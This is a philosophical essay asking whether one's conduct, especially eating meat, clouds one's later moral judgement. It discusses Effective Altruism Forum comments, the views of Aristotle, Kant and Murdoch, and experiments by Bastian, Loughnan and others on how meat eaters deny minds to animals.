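# Choosing actions for their effect on one's own future moral judgement

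## The question, with one person's diet as the example

An action can change the person who does it, and it may affect how well they later tell right from wrong. Aristotle thought that conduct shapes moral understanding, and psychologists have since tested parts of this idea in experiments. When people choose what to do, should they give weight to the effect on their own future moral judgement, and if so, how much?

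People have argued this most directly over meat. *An uncomfortable thought experiment for anti-speciesist non-vegans* (JackM, 2022) addresses people who eat meat even though they believe a being's interests count equally whatever its species, a view the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation*. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers. JackM was surprised by one of the meat-eaters' reasons, that giving up animal products did so little compared with donating or changing career that they could ignore it. JackM asked them to imagine a society that farms severely disabled humans for food, humans with roughly the mental capacities of a pig, and argued that anyone who would refuse that meat should be just as firmly against eating the animals we farm now.

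Thomas Kwa, who was not vegan, replied the same morning. He basically agreed that the value of a vegan diet was small compared with that of his career, but he thought the strongest argument for being vegan was that it "improves moral clarity". A fully vegan diet would have been very inconvenient for him for nutritional reasons, so he avoided only chicken and some eggs, the foods he thought caused the most suffering for their quantity. He called this "kind of an arbitrary policy", but it was almost no burden, and he thought it gave him part of the clarity and some sense of what he still lacked.

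Kwa's comment is useful because he treated his diet as something that affects his own mind, and through it all his later decisions. He did not defend his meals by denying that animals matter, and he did not list sparing chickens as the benefit of avoiding chicken. The comment is a few lines long and offers no evidence that diet has this effect.

### What the action does, and what it does to the agent

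The direct effect of an action is its effect on the world by any route other than the agent's own later judgement. When someone stops eating chicken, the direct effect is mostly that farms raise slightly fewer chickens in bad conditions. In *My Problem with Veganism and Deontology*, sammyboiz (2024) used an estimate from the same forum to work out that a lifetime of veganism does about as much good as giving $1,000 to effective animal charities, and preferred to give the money. The figure is rough, but even if it is ten times too low, a person who gives away a tenth of an ordinary salary will give more than the corrected amount within a few years, so Kwa's comparison between diet and career probably still holds.

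An action's effect on later judgement is how much it changes the accuracy of the agent's future judgements, and this need not scale with the action's direct effect. Kwa wrote that regularly eating the human meat in JackM's story would dull his morality more if people saw it as a high-suffering delicacy, like foie gras or shark fin, because the habit would reinforce his identity as an immoral person. If he is right, two meals that involve the same suffering could dull the eater's morality by different amounts, depending on what the eater takes each meal to mean. Kwa also distinguished whether a food dulls morality from whether it involves much suffering and whether the thought of it disgusts him, and he said that the dulling was what drove his impact.

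Other benefits of a diet are easy to confuse with this one. Marcus Abramovitch, who is vegan, replied to sammyboiz with five reasons of his own in rough order of importance, and put the suffering he spares animals last. His first reason was that his meals remind him of the moral worth of animals two to five times a day, when he would otherwise have almost no occasion to think about it. The second was relief from cognitive dissonance, the strain of believing one thing and doing another. He wrote that it took him about a year of being vegan to begin to feel viscerally that animals had moral worth, and he thought the change had carried over into his donations and his choice of causes. The third and fourth were the effect on people who notice his diet and ask about it, and his standing with animal advocates outside effective altruism, who listen more readily to someone they regard as one of their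 own.

Only the reminder and the relief from dissonance work through Abramovitch's own judgement. The curious acquaintance and the trusting advocate are direct effects in the sense just given, because the diet affects the world through other people's minds. A remark by Jeff Kaufman in the same discussion provides a test for telling the two kinds of effect apart. He thought that many effective altruists would not make the sacrifice of being vegan if nobody could ever know what they ate. Their diet could then no longer set an example or affect their reputation, but eating meat would still have whatever effect it has on their own judgement.

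Good feeling also passes Kaufman's test, so one has to set it aside separately. A clean conscience is pleasant whether or not it improves a person's judgement. sammyboiz thought it praiseworthy to give up a clean conscience for better outcomes, and someone who worries about clarity can agree, since their concern is future mistakes that would harm others. Motivation is a harder case, because the same feeling could make a person try harder and judge worse. Michael St Jules, commenting under JackM's post, was reluctant to lose his discomfort at eating animal products because it might be an important source of ethical motivation for him. He added that guilt and shame might also lead him to give too much weight to the short term over the far future.

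sammyboiz had a sharp reply to the argument from dissonance. If the aim is to give animals more weight in one's thinking, why does nobody recommend getting a pet? Dissonance varies a great deal between people, sammyboiz said, and is no basis for prescribing veganism to anyone else. Abramovitch answered that it really is hard to believe both that eating animals is fine and that one has a moral compulsion to prevent their suffering when a dollar can spare hundreds of them a great deal of it. His answer explains why a diet might do something that a pet would not, since most pet owners eat meat without any sense of contradiction. It leaves the point about variation standing. Even if the effect is real, it may be large for Abramovitch and close to nothing for the next person.

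### Judging, noticing and seeing clearly

A moral judgement is a person's verdict on what is right, wrong or important in a case. Examples are "battery farming is wrong" and "this charity matters more than that one". Mistakes in the second kind of judgement can badly misdirect a career devoted to doing good.

Moral perception is noticing the morally relevant features of a situation before any explicit reasoning begins. *Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) quotes at length an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting in a subway carriage, and one of the passengers who have to stand is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her without paying her particular attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John may have excellent principles about helping strangers, but he has not noticed that they apply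 here. Blum's *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) draws the general lesson that good principles and skill in deliberation may come to nothing unless people recognise moral situations as moral and see the character of those situations accurately.

Philosophers dispute whether people literally perceive wrongness as they perceive colour. Vance and Werner defend a more modest account that doesn't require such perception, and it is enough here. They hold that attention tends to go to morally relevant features, such as a person's wince of pain, and that a shift in attention can change the judgement that follows.

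Diet could in principle affect either stage. A man who never connects the chicken on his plate with a living bird fails at perception. Another man thinks about the bird but wants his dinner, so he talks himself into believing that chickens cannot suffer. He perceives adequately but judges badly. Abramovitch's daily reminder would help the first man, and the relief from dissonance would help the second.

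Moral clarity means doing both things accurately, without distortion by one's own interests or habits. Clouding is a loss of moral clarity that the agent's own conduct has caused, and Kwa's phrase "morality-dulling" refers to the same thing. Neither "clarity" nor "clouding" refers to a feeling here. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen instead uses "clarity" for the sensation of having understood something. He explains that this sensation is risky because people have limited time to think and treat it as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough. A false sense of clarity therefore stops them before they find the mistake.

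A hospital doctor eats the lunches that drug companies provide and is certain that they don't affect what she prescribes. *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* (2026) summarises large American studies that have linked company payments to physicians with more prescribing of the promoted drugs. Some research has found a link even for a free lunch. Her certainty is common. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman and colleagues, 2001) surveyed doctors in training and found that 61% said industry promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other physicians were equally unaffected. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* (2016) synthesised 15 studies and found in all of them that physicians almost always thought contact with drug representatives could sway their colleagues but not themselves.

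The link with prescribing does not prove that the lunch changed the doctor, because companies may prefer to feed doctors who already like their products. Whatever explains the link, the gap between 61% and 16% means that many of the doctors surveyed were wrong about themselves or about their colleagues, since most doctors cannot be exceptions to what is true of most doctors. They could not tell which from how sure they felt. If the lunches do sway our doctor, her judgement is clouded even though she feels certain, and her patients are worse off.

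This makes the matter hard to settle by introspection. Zachary Brown, another commenter under JackM's post, said that before he became vegan he had underestimated how far eating meat was dulling him, and that it was hard to know "until I experienced otherwise". Tyrone Barugh, who felt comfortable eating grass-fed New Zealand beef, said that having once worked on a dairy and beef farm might have biased him. Barugh's caution seems right, and it applies to Brown as well. A person who changes his diet, and perhaps some of his friends along with it, may well come to feel that he now sees what he used to miss, whether or not his moral judgement has improved.

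### Terms for weighing the choice

To find the expected value of an option whose outcome is uncertain, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this as a weighted average. A 1-in-100 chance of preventing 1,000 deaths has an expected value of 10 deaths prevented, which is higher than that of preventing 5 for certain. By the same arithmetic, a small chance that a habit will distort a very large decision can matter a good deal.

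Consequentialism is the view that what a person ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the essential claim is that "certain normative properties depend only on consequences". Kwa described himself as consequentialist enough that his impact was most of what he cared about. He still has to take clouding into account, because his own worse judgement next year is also a consequence.

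Precommitment is a step that an agent takes now to make a later choice harder, subject to a penalty, or impossible, as when a guest hands over the car keys before the first drink. Kwa's rule about chicken is a weak precommitment at best, since he could break it at the next meal without penalty. The rule is also a partial commitment, which is a self-imposed rule that covers only some of the conduct a person suspects is wrong.

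### The general question

The same thing can happen with choices other than diet. An official who accepts small favours may stop noticing that they are favours, and a soldier who obeys an order to be cruel may come to believe that his victims deserved it. But the direct effect of the soldier's act is so grave that nobody needs an argument about his future judgement to condemn it. Kwa, by contrast, sees the direct effect of his diet as small compared with that of other things he could do, so its effect on his judgement might decide what he should eat. Diet is also easier to study than bribery or war because it comes in degrees, and people can change it and change it back.

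JackM's story moved Kwa slightly towards thinking that eating meat dulls morality, but probably not enough to change what he ate. Whether he was right to stop there depends first on whether conduct changes moral judgement at all, which is partly a matter for experiment. If it does, how much weight should that carry against nutrition, convenience and time for other work? Kwa also supposed that giving up the worst foods would give him some of the clarity. Can a partial commitment protect his judgement like that, or would he mainly become comfortable with the exceptions? If he did change his diet and his moral views changed with it, someone would have to decide whether the change was an improvement, and Kwa himself might have answered differently before it than after.

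## How conduct shapes moral perception in Aristotle, Kant and Murdoch

When Thomas Kwa wrote that a vegan diet improves moral clarity, he assumed that what people do can change what they later notice and approve of. Philosophers have described several ways this might happen. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, thought that habits change which goals look good to us. Immanuel Kant, in the eighteenth century, thought that cruelty weakens a feeling that morality relies on. The twentieth-century novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that self-absorption stops us from seeing other people as they are, and that patient attention can correct this. Psychologists have since tried to test such effects in the laboratory. The three philosophers' accounts differ on how a diet could affect moral judgement, and on whether a person could undo the damage.

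### Aristotle on habit and the apparent good

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that "states of character arise out of like activities". People become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Practice can also make them worse, since playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players. A stone, by contrast, falls by nature, and throwing it up ten thousand times won't train it to move upwards.

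Aristotle argued that a person can do just acts without yet being just, as someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at another's suggestion without knowing grammar. A just person knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. The pleasure he takes in acting well is a sign of how far his character has developed. Someone who gladly abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate, while someone who abstains but resents it is still self-indulgent. By this measure, a new vegan who misses chicken at every meal has done some temperate acts but is not yet temperate.

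Aristotle thought that people's ends, the things they act for, depend on their character. Each person wishes for what appears good to him, and what appears good varies with character, much as what tastes bitter or sweet varies between the sick and the healthy. The good man differs from others chiefly in seeing the truth in each class of things. When people misjudge what is good, the usual cause is pleasure, which appears good when it is not.

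Aristotle argued that if a man is somehow responsible for his state of character, he is also somehow responsible for how the good appears to him. He was answering a possible objection that nobody controls this appearance, and so nobody is to blame for pursuing the wrong thing. His examples are a man who made himself ill by ignoring his doctors and a man who threw a stone. The first cannot get well just by wishing to, and the second cannot call the stone back, but both could have acted differently earlier.

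This makes people only "partly" responsible, in Aristotle's own word. He also argued that even if nature fixes each person's ends, good and bad people still choose what they do in pursuit of them, so vice is as voluntary as virtue. His argument is weakest when applied to childhood, because he thought that the habits we form from our earliest youth make "all the difference", and children do not choose their upbringing. Most meat-eaters learned to eat meat long before they could ask whether they should. They are probably responsible, at most, for continuing once they have begun to suspect that it might be wrong.

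Aristotle thought that pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do, but not every kind of judgement. A glutton can still judge correctly that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Reasoning about action, however, starts from a premise about what is best, and a man whom pleasure or pain has ruined cannot see the right premise. Aristotle wrote that wickedness "causes us to be deceived about the starting-points of action". Such a man may still be clever, which for Aristotle means good at finding the means to whatever end he has set himself.

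This should worry people who choose careers and charities by careful calculation. If Aristotle is right, clouded moral perception doesn't affect their arithmetic. A donor who gave animals too little weight from the start could correctly compare the cost of sparing one animal across ten charities and see nothing wrong in her sums.

The line between judgements about what to do and other judgements is less clear than the triangle example suggests. A man's appetite can lead him to convince himself that chickens cannot suffer, which is a belief about chickens and not about what to do. The contrast probably holds in a weaker form: the more a belief bears on something we want, the less we should trust our own judgement of it.

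### Kant on the feeling that cruelty dulls

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that savage and cruel treatment of animals dulls our compassion for their suffering, and so gradually weakens a natural predisposition that is "very serviceable to morality" in our relations with other people. He also thought the urge to destroy beautiful lifeless things, such as crystals, weakens our ability to love something without wanting to use it. Smashing a crystal need not hurt anybody, so this argument rests entirely on what the act does to the agent.

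In the *Lectures on Ethics*, which come from notes taken by his students, Kant said that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does not fail in a duty to the dog, but damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to mankind. Kant also described William Hogarth's engravings of the stages of cruelty, which begin with a child tormenting a dog or a cat, continue with a grown man driving his cart over a child, and end in murder. He said that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries, because they were used to the sight of death and hardened by it.

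The doctors do not fit the pattern, because they see death while trying to prevent it. If their work hardened them, the cause would have to be exposure to death rather than cruelty, and someone who buys chicken in a supermarket gets hardly any exposure. Kant also allowed people to kill animals, provided they did it quickly and without pain. Christine Korsgaard (2004) notes in *Fellow Creatures* that eating animals comes up in his discussion only indirectly, through the butchers. His argument is therefore hard to extend to someone eating an ordinary dinner. One could argue that the eater has to avoid thinking about the farm to enjoy his meal, and that this avoidance damages his moral perception, but that argument is closer to Murdoch's.

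Kant held that we have duties *regarding* animals but none *to* them, because he thought only a being who can take part in making moral laws can place us under an obligation. The idea that we owe such duties to somebody other than the animal is much older, and Nico Müller finds it in Aquinas, Maimonides and the Stoics. Many readers have complained that Kant misidentifies the victim of cruelty, since when a man kicks a dog, the obvious victim is the dog. Arthur Schopenhauer objected in the nineteenth century that Kant would have us sympathise with animals only for practice. Broadie and Pybus (1974), in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, thought Kant's view conflicted so seriously with ordinary morality that we must reject his whole rationalist approach. They held that a creature's capacity to suffer is enough to make it an object of direct moral concern.

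The argument from dulled feeling also has a practical weakness. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, points out that it would give us no reason to avoid cruelty to animals if someone proved that such cruelty had no effect on how people treat one another. Baranzke replies that this was never Kant's main argument. Kant placed the passage on cruelty to animals among the perfect duties to oneself, strict duties that he regarded as the foundation of all the others. If he had objected to cruelty because of its effects, he would have put the passage with our duties to other people, or with the looser duty to improve oneself. On this reading, a cruel man violates a duty to himself as a moral being, even if his cruelty never changes how he treats other people.

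The reply answers the worry about evidence, but it is less effective against the objection that, on Kant's account, the dog is still not the one wronged. Wilson (2023), in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, accepts that Kant's theory centres on human beings and argues that it can still protect animals, but someone can protect an animal without owing it anything.

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, divided Kant's view into two claims: that we owe it to ourselves to be kind to animals, and that we should be kind to them because cruelty to animals promotes cruelty to people. Korsgaard argued that the second claim is incoherent because, if animals are enough like us for someone to be cruel to them, whatever is wrong with cruelty to people is also wrong with cruelty to animals.

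This seems right, and it affects what "dulling" can mean. If the suffering of animals did not matter in itself, a man who stopped feeling for them would have lost something useful, but he would not have made a mistake about them. In the earlier lecture, Korsgaard traced the difficulty to Kant's picture of the emotions. For Kant, sympathy is like a taste for helping that happens to coincide with duty. On the Aristotelian view, which Korsgaard prefers, sympathy may be a way of perceiving the reasons themselves. We need something like the Aristotelian view to say that a person who loses sympathy sees less accurately and is not just less inclined to help.

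Kwa can accept this objection, since he never denied that animals matter. It would count against him only if he said that hurting hens is wrong *because* it dulls his moral sensitivity.

### Murdoch on attention

Murdoch's best-known example comes from "The Idea of Perfection", an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and tiresomely juvenile, but she behaves beautifully to her and hides these feelings. Murdoch supposes that the couple have emigrated or that D has died, so that any further change takes place in M's mind. M could hold on to her grievance, but she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, and youthful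 rather than juvenile.

M has learned nothing new about D, and her outward behaviour is as good as it always was. Murdoch thought that M had still done something, and that it was moral. She was arguing against philosophers who looked for morality mainly in visible acts and moments of decision. She called what M did attention, a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used to mean a just and loving gaze at a particular person or thing. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* explains that for Murdoch most of moral life consists in how we attend and respond from one moment to the next.

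Murdoch argued that attention goes on continuously and gradually builds up the world in which a person chooses, so most of the choosing is over by the time an important decision arrives. In an extension of Murdoch's example, D returns as a widow and asks to live with M. M faces a different decision if she still sees a pert, common girl than if she sees a lively young woman in trouble. She could deliberate with perfect fairness in both cases and reach opposite answers.

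Murdoch's original example makes a good case that a person's vision can change without any change in her conduct. It cannot establish that vision governs conduct, because Murdoch set it up so that M has nothing to decide. That further claim is partly empirical, and it is easy to believe in small cases, such as that of John in Lawrence Blum's subway carriage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* lists Blum and John McDowell among the philosophers Murdoch inspired. McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) argues for a related idea more rigorously. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires. Each time, he acts because the situation requires it, so he must be aware that it does. McDowell concludes that a kind person has "a reliable sensitivity" to a certain sort of requirement, that this sensitivity gives him knowledge, and that we might call it a sort of perceptual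 capacity. He can have it without thinking of the word "kind".

If this is correct, becoming less kind would be the same thing as becoming worse at noticing what kindness requires, so it is misleading to say that bad conduct spoils a person's character and then, as a side effect, their perception. McDowell also suggested that a strong desire can blur a person's attention to what matters even when they know what they ought to do.

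Neither philosopher quite gives Kwa the link he needs from outward conduct to perception. M behaved faultlessly towards D even while she saw her badly. Similarly, someone could give up all animal products for his health and never think about animals. On Murdoch's account, a diet would have to affect perception by changing what a person attends to. A man who eats chicken four times a week has a reason each time to avoid thinking about hens. Murdoch would probably have seen the point of Marcus Abramovitch's daily reminder, as long as he did not let it become a thought about his own goodness.

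### Whether a person can repair the damage

Aristotle thought that conduct can corrupt a person's ends, Kant thought that it can dull a feeling, and Murdoch thought that self-absorption takes over a person's attention. Given these differences, it makes sense that they disagree about recovery.

Aristotle was the most pessimistic, though only about the self-indulgent man, who pursues excessive pleasures by choice and thinks he ought to. Such a man is unlikely to repent, and a man who cannot repent cannot be cured. Arguing with him is no use, because people learn the right starting points from good habits rather than argument, and he sees nothing wrong with the habits he has. The incontinent man, who gives in to appetite against his own judgement, is much better off because he still knows what he should do and others can persuade him to change. Aristotle compared wickedness to consumption, which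 is permanent, and incontinence to epilepsy, which comes and goes.

Some of the people JackM wrote to think they should not eat animals but eat them anyway. In Aristotle's terms they are incontinent, and their discomfort shows that they still have the right starting point. Michael St Jules therefore had a reason to be reluctant to lose his own discomfort. Kwa is harder to place because he defends his policy as a sensible compromise, and both a clear-sighted person with real nutritional problems and a self-indulgent person would do the same.

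Kant told his students that a bad temperament may be beyond correction but that a person can always convert a bad character into a good one, because character works by principles and people can adopt better ones. Even a vicious man has a concept of virtue, can recognise evil and "is not dead to moral feeling". His first task is to keep away from everything that discourages his inclination to goodness, which Kant thought was well within the man's power. So when cruelty has dulled a man's compassion, he can still use his reason to rebuild it.

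Murdoch was less sure that we can make ourselves morally better. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, describes how she adopted Freud's picture of the mind as a secular version of original sin, and asked whether we can improve ourselves as well as how. She put little faith in willpower at the moment of choice and more in looking at something outside oneself. In one example, she is at a window, anxious and resentful, brooding on some injury to her prestige, when she notices a hovering kestrel. For a while she thinks only of the kestrel, and when she returns to her grievance it seems less important. The effect may not last, but she did not already have to be a good person to experience it.

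The disagreement affects how cautious a person should be. A habit that might leave someone permanently unable to see what is wrong with it is much worse than one that impairs their judgement for a year, even if the chance of permanence is small. These philosophers argued from observation of themselves and others, and their arguments don't show how often people lose this ability permanently.

### How a clouded agent could find out

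Aristotle wrote that "vice is unconscious of itself", which creates a problem for anyone who wants to take clouding into account. A man whose habits have thoroughly clouded his judgement will deny it, just as a man with clear judgement would. Such a denial is therefore very weak evidence of clear judgement, like the doctors' assurances about free lunches.

Kant described how someone might come to misjudge himself morally. This person adjusts the moral law until it fits his inclinations and convenience, then thinks well of himself for obeying it. Kant called this feeling of moral self-sufficiency "an incurable hallucination", which is hard to reconcile with his view that a bad character can always be converted. Perhaps someone can keep the concept of evil but be unable to apply it to himself.

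An agent whose moral judgement is thoroughly distorted probably cannot discover this on his own, because any check he ran would start from the same false idea of what is best. But most people have only one or two habits that might be distorting some of their judgements, and they otherwise judge tolerably well.

Such a person can work out where his judgement is likely to be wrong, even if he can't see the mistakes themselves. Aristotle advised people to notice what they are easily carried towards, which they can tell from the pleasure and pain they feel, and to guard against pleasure most of all, since "we do not judge it impartially". M recognised that she was jealous before she saw anything new in D, and that was reason enough to look again. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without first proving that the shares have changed her mind. Similarly, someone who likes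 chicken and would find it a nuisance to give up already knows that he is a poor judge of whether he may eat it, though this doesn't tell him that he is wrong.

He can also use judgements that appetite doesn't distort. Readers of JackM's story reach a verdict on a kind of meat they have no wish to eat. Noticing that this verdict conflicts with their verdict on pork is closer to geometry than to deciding what to eat. But the inconsistency doesn't show which verdict to give up, and a clever person can nearly always find a difference between the cases that seems to justify both.

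On important questions, Aristotle observed, we consult others because we distrust our own ability to decide, and he thought we should listen to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say. But someone whose judgement is clouded by habit is likely to choose advisers who share the habit. The jury rule Kant reported avoids this problem because it excluded butchers by their trade, which anyone could check, and did not depend on whether they felt hardened. A meat eater could similarly consult people who do not eat meat, though they may have distortions of their own, since a vegan of twenty years, for example, has a strong motive to believe the choice was right.

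Finally, he can change what he does and see whether things look different, as Zachary Brown did. Aristotle advised people to pull hard against their own leanings, the way they would straighten a bent stick. But if habits shape how things appear, the new appearance comes from the new habits and is not necessarily the true one. Aristotle's standard was the good man, who sees things as they are, but this doesn't help someone who cannot tell who the good man is. Still, after a few months without meat, a person has two views to compare instead of one, and he can put both to his critics.

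Kwa needs some doubt to start on any of this, and he may not always have it. Aristotle wrote that we control the beginning of our states of character, but that their gradual progress is no more obvious than that of an illness. If Kwa's suspicion about meat is correct, he can examine it better now than after another ten years of eating meat.

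## Experiments on whether actions change later moral judgement

Thomas Kwa's claim about moral clarity implies that eating meat makes a person's later moral judgement worse. Comparing vegetarians with meat eaters cannot settle this, because although vegetarians credit farm animals with richer minds than meat eaters do, many may have given up meat because they already thought so. To test whether actions change judgement, researchers have to assign people's actions, preferably at random, and then ask each group the same questions. A handful of experiments on meat come close to this. In most of them, people's judgements shifted slightly within minutes, and nobody checked whether the shift lasted.

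### Eating beef and then judging a cow

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked people to eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then answer questions about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected whether they thought the cow had the mental states needed to suffer.

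These participants ate before they judged, the order Kwa's claim requires. But a person who has just eaten beef differs in two ways from one who has just eaten nuts. He has eaten an animal, and he is also thinking of cows as food.

Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, isolated the effect of thinking of an animal as food. Eighty Americans read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, a country none of them had visited. One group read only about the living animal. A second also read that storms often knock tree kangaroos out of trees and kill them. The other two groups read that local people cook and eat tree kangaroos, which they hunt in one version and pick up dead after storms in the other.

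Participants thought the tree kangaroo less able to suffer when told that local people ate it, whether or not those people had killed it. Being told that it died in a storm and wasn't cooked had no such effect. The overall difference between food and non-food descriptions in how far participants thought the animal deserved moral treatment was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it. Describing the animal as food was linked to moral concern only indirectly, through the animal's perceived capacity to suffer.

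The participants had not harmed tree kangaroos and had no meal of their own to justify. Some of the effect of eating dried beef might therefore come from thinking about beef, which reading a menu could also prompt. If so, giving up beef would help only to the extent that it stopped someone from seeing cows as food, which may be difficult in a country where most other people eat them.

### Telling meat eaters about the slaughterhouse

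*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reported three further studies, all with students at a large Australian university. In the first, students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, memory and planning, and said whether they would eat each one. Excluding vegetarians left 63 students. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it, with a correlation of −.42, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

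This correlation compares animals with one another. Students may see less mind in animals because they eat them, or they may avoid eating animals that they think have minds. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, fixed their methods and analysis in advance and repeated the comparison with 959 American meat eaters. They found almost the same correlation, −.45. When they compared people with one another instead, the correlation between willingness to eat animals and the mind people saw in them was only −.06.

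Clouding is a claim about people, so the more relevant figure is −.06, which is close to zero. However, all of these participants ate meat. A sample that included vegetarians would probably have shown a stronger relationship, but it could not have shown the direction of influence.

In their second study, Bastian and colleagues tried to change how meat eaters saw an animal. They showed 66 students a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field, with a caption saying it would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass. The students rated its mental capacities. After about five minutes on an unrelated task, they saw the other animal, also in a field, but this caption said it would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. The students rated the mental capacities of the animal bound for slaughter slightly lower.

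Everyone saw the grazing animal first, so people may just give lower ratings the second time. A group of 57 vegetarians rated the two animals almost identically, at 5.06 and 5.07 on a seven-point scale, which is some evidence against this explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the vegetarians were a little older and filled in the questionnaire near a vegetarian restaurant. Jacobs and colleagues kept the same order in their replication, so they could not rule the explanation out.

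In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) asked American meat eaters to choose a meat dish to cook in the coming week, then showed them a cow or a pig either standing in a field or on its way to becoming meat. Each person saw both descriptions, and the researchers did vary which came first. The order made no difference, and people again saw less mind in the animal described as meat.

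| Study | Meat eaters | Order of captions | Mind rating, grazing | Mind rating, slaughter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | Fixed | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | Fixed | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues | 311 | Varied | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |

Psychologists usually report such differences as *d*, the difference divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. The published values are 0.40 for the original, 0.30 for the replication and 0.15 for the study that varied the order. These values are not comparable, so they don't show that the effect shrinks with each better study. The 0.40 and 0.30 come from dividing by the spread of the individual drops, whereas 0.15 matches the result of dividing by the spread of the ratings. Dividing by the spread of the ratings in all three studies gives about 0.26, 0.15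 and 0.15.

The effect is probably real but small, at a fifth of a point or less on a seven-point scale in the two larger samples. The researchers changed what people read while everyone went on eating as usual, so the effect comes from the reading and not from conduct. The only evidence about conduct is the comparison with vegetarians, and the researchers did not assign anyone to be vegetarian.

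The size of the drop also varied between people. Across two studies, Tan and colleagues found signs that people lowered their ratings more if they were more committed to eating meat, less open to ideas and experience, or worse at managing their emotions. In the larger study, commitment to eating meat made no significant difference. Still, the pattern gives some support to sammyboiz's objection that dissonance varies too much between people to justify advice for everybody.

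### Expecting to eat the beef

The third study by Bastian and colleagues bears most directly on conduct. The researchers told 128 students that the study was about consumer behaviour. Each student first rated the mind of a cow or a sheep, in what they were told was a separate pilot study. After about 20 minutes on another task, the students saw a list of foods that they might have to eat, several of them meat. Anyone who objected could instead cross out the letter *e* in a passage of text. Eight people declined to eat meat, leaving 120 who had agreed that they might eat it.

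The experimenters then asked everyone to write an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. They told some students they would sample that meat afterwards and others they would sample apples. A bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat were on the table while everyone wrote. After the essays, the experimenters went to fetch plates and asked the students to rate a second animal while they waited. Students expecting beef, for example, had rated a sheep at the start and now rated a cow.

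Ratings hardly changed among students who expected apples, going from 4.40 to 4.38, but fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those who expected meat. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant and roughly half a standard deviation, but with 120 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations.

This design deals with several of the problems above. Both groups rated an animal twice, so a tendency to give lower ratings the second time cannot explain the gap. Both had been thinking about cattle or sheep as food, so the effect that Bratanova and colleagues found cannot easily explain it either. The eight who declined dropped out before anyone learned what they would be eating. The remaining difference between the groups is that one was about to eat the animal.

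The students gave their ratings before eating anything, so the experiment tests the effect of expecting a meal, not of eating one. Students who wrote an essay on meat production and expected an apple showed no drop in their ratings, which is hard to square with the earlier study, where a one-sentence caption about an abattoir was enough to produce one. Bastian and colleagues suggested that the captions used harsher words, such as "butchered", and that the promise of an apple made people feel less implicated. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results.

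The replication by Jacobs and colleagues covered the ratings of 32 animals and the slaughterhouse captions, but not the roast beef study. FORRT's *Don't Mind Meat?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their work as the only replication of the 2012 paper. People who cite the paper as successfully replicated are therefore right only about the two studies that provide the least evidence about conduct. Someone should repeat the roast beef study with several hundred people.

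### Avoiding what one would rather not know

A person can also protect a habit by not finding things out. In *Unpalatable truths*, Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in Britain and the United States to see whether people more committed to eating meat avoided information about the minds of farm animals. They measured commitment with statements such as "I don't want to eat meals without meat."

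Among 311 British meat eaters, the more committed were somewhat more likely to say they would rather not know about food animals' sentience (r = .26). In the next two studies, researchers asked a total of 429 people how interested they were in reading different scientific articles. More committed meat eaters were less interested in articles about clever pigs, but just as interested as others in articles about clever dogs and about what pigs cannot do.

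The last two studies recorded behaviour. Across both, 707 people scrolled through a website, either a scientific article or an online butcher's shop, while pop-up windows interrupted them with facts about what an animal can think or feel. The more committed people were to eating meat, the faster they closed windows about pigs, cows and chickens. More committed people were no quicker than others to close windows about dogs, cats and horses. Commitment did not significantly predict whether people clicked to find out more, though hardly anybody did.

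The comparison with dogs shows that committed meat eaters aren't just less interested in animals in general. But the associations are small. A person one standard deviation higher in commitment was, on average, only 0.15 standard deviations less interested in the clever pigs. The researchers also measured commitment rather than changing it, so the influence could run the other way, because someone who has never been curious about pigs has had fewer reasons to stop eating pork.

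If the habit does cause the avoidance, the avoidance could do more lasting damage than a lower rating before dinner. Leach and colleagues point out that people who take in an unwelcome fact and disregard it may still remember it later, whereas a fact they never read cannot influence them. Iris Murdoch's account of attention suggests a similar worry.

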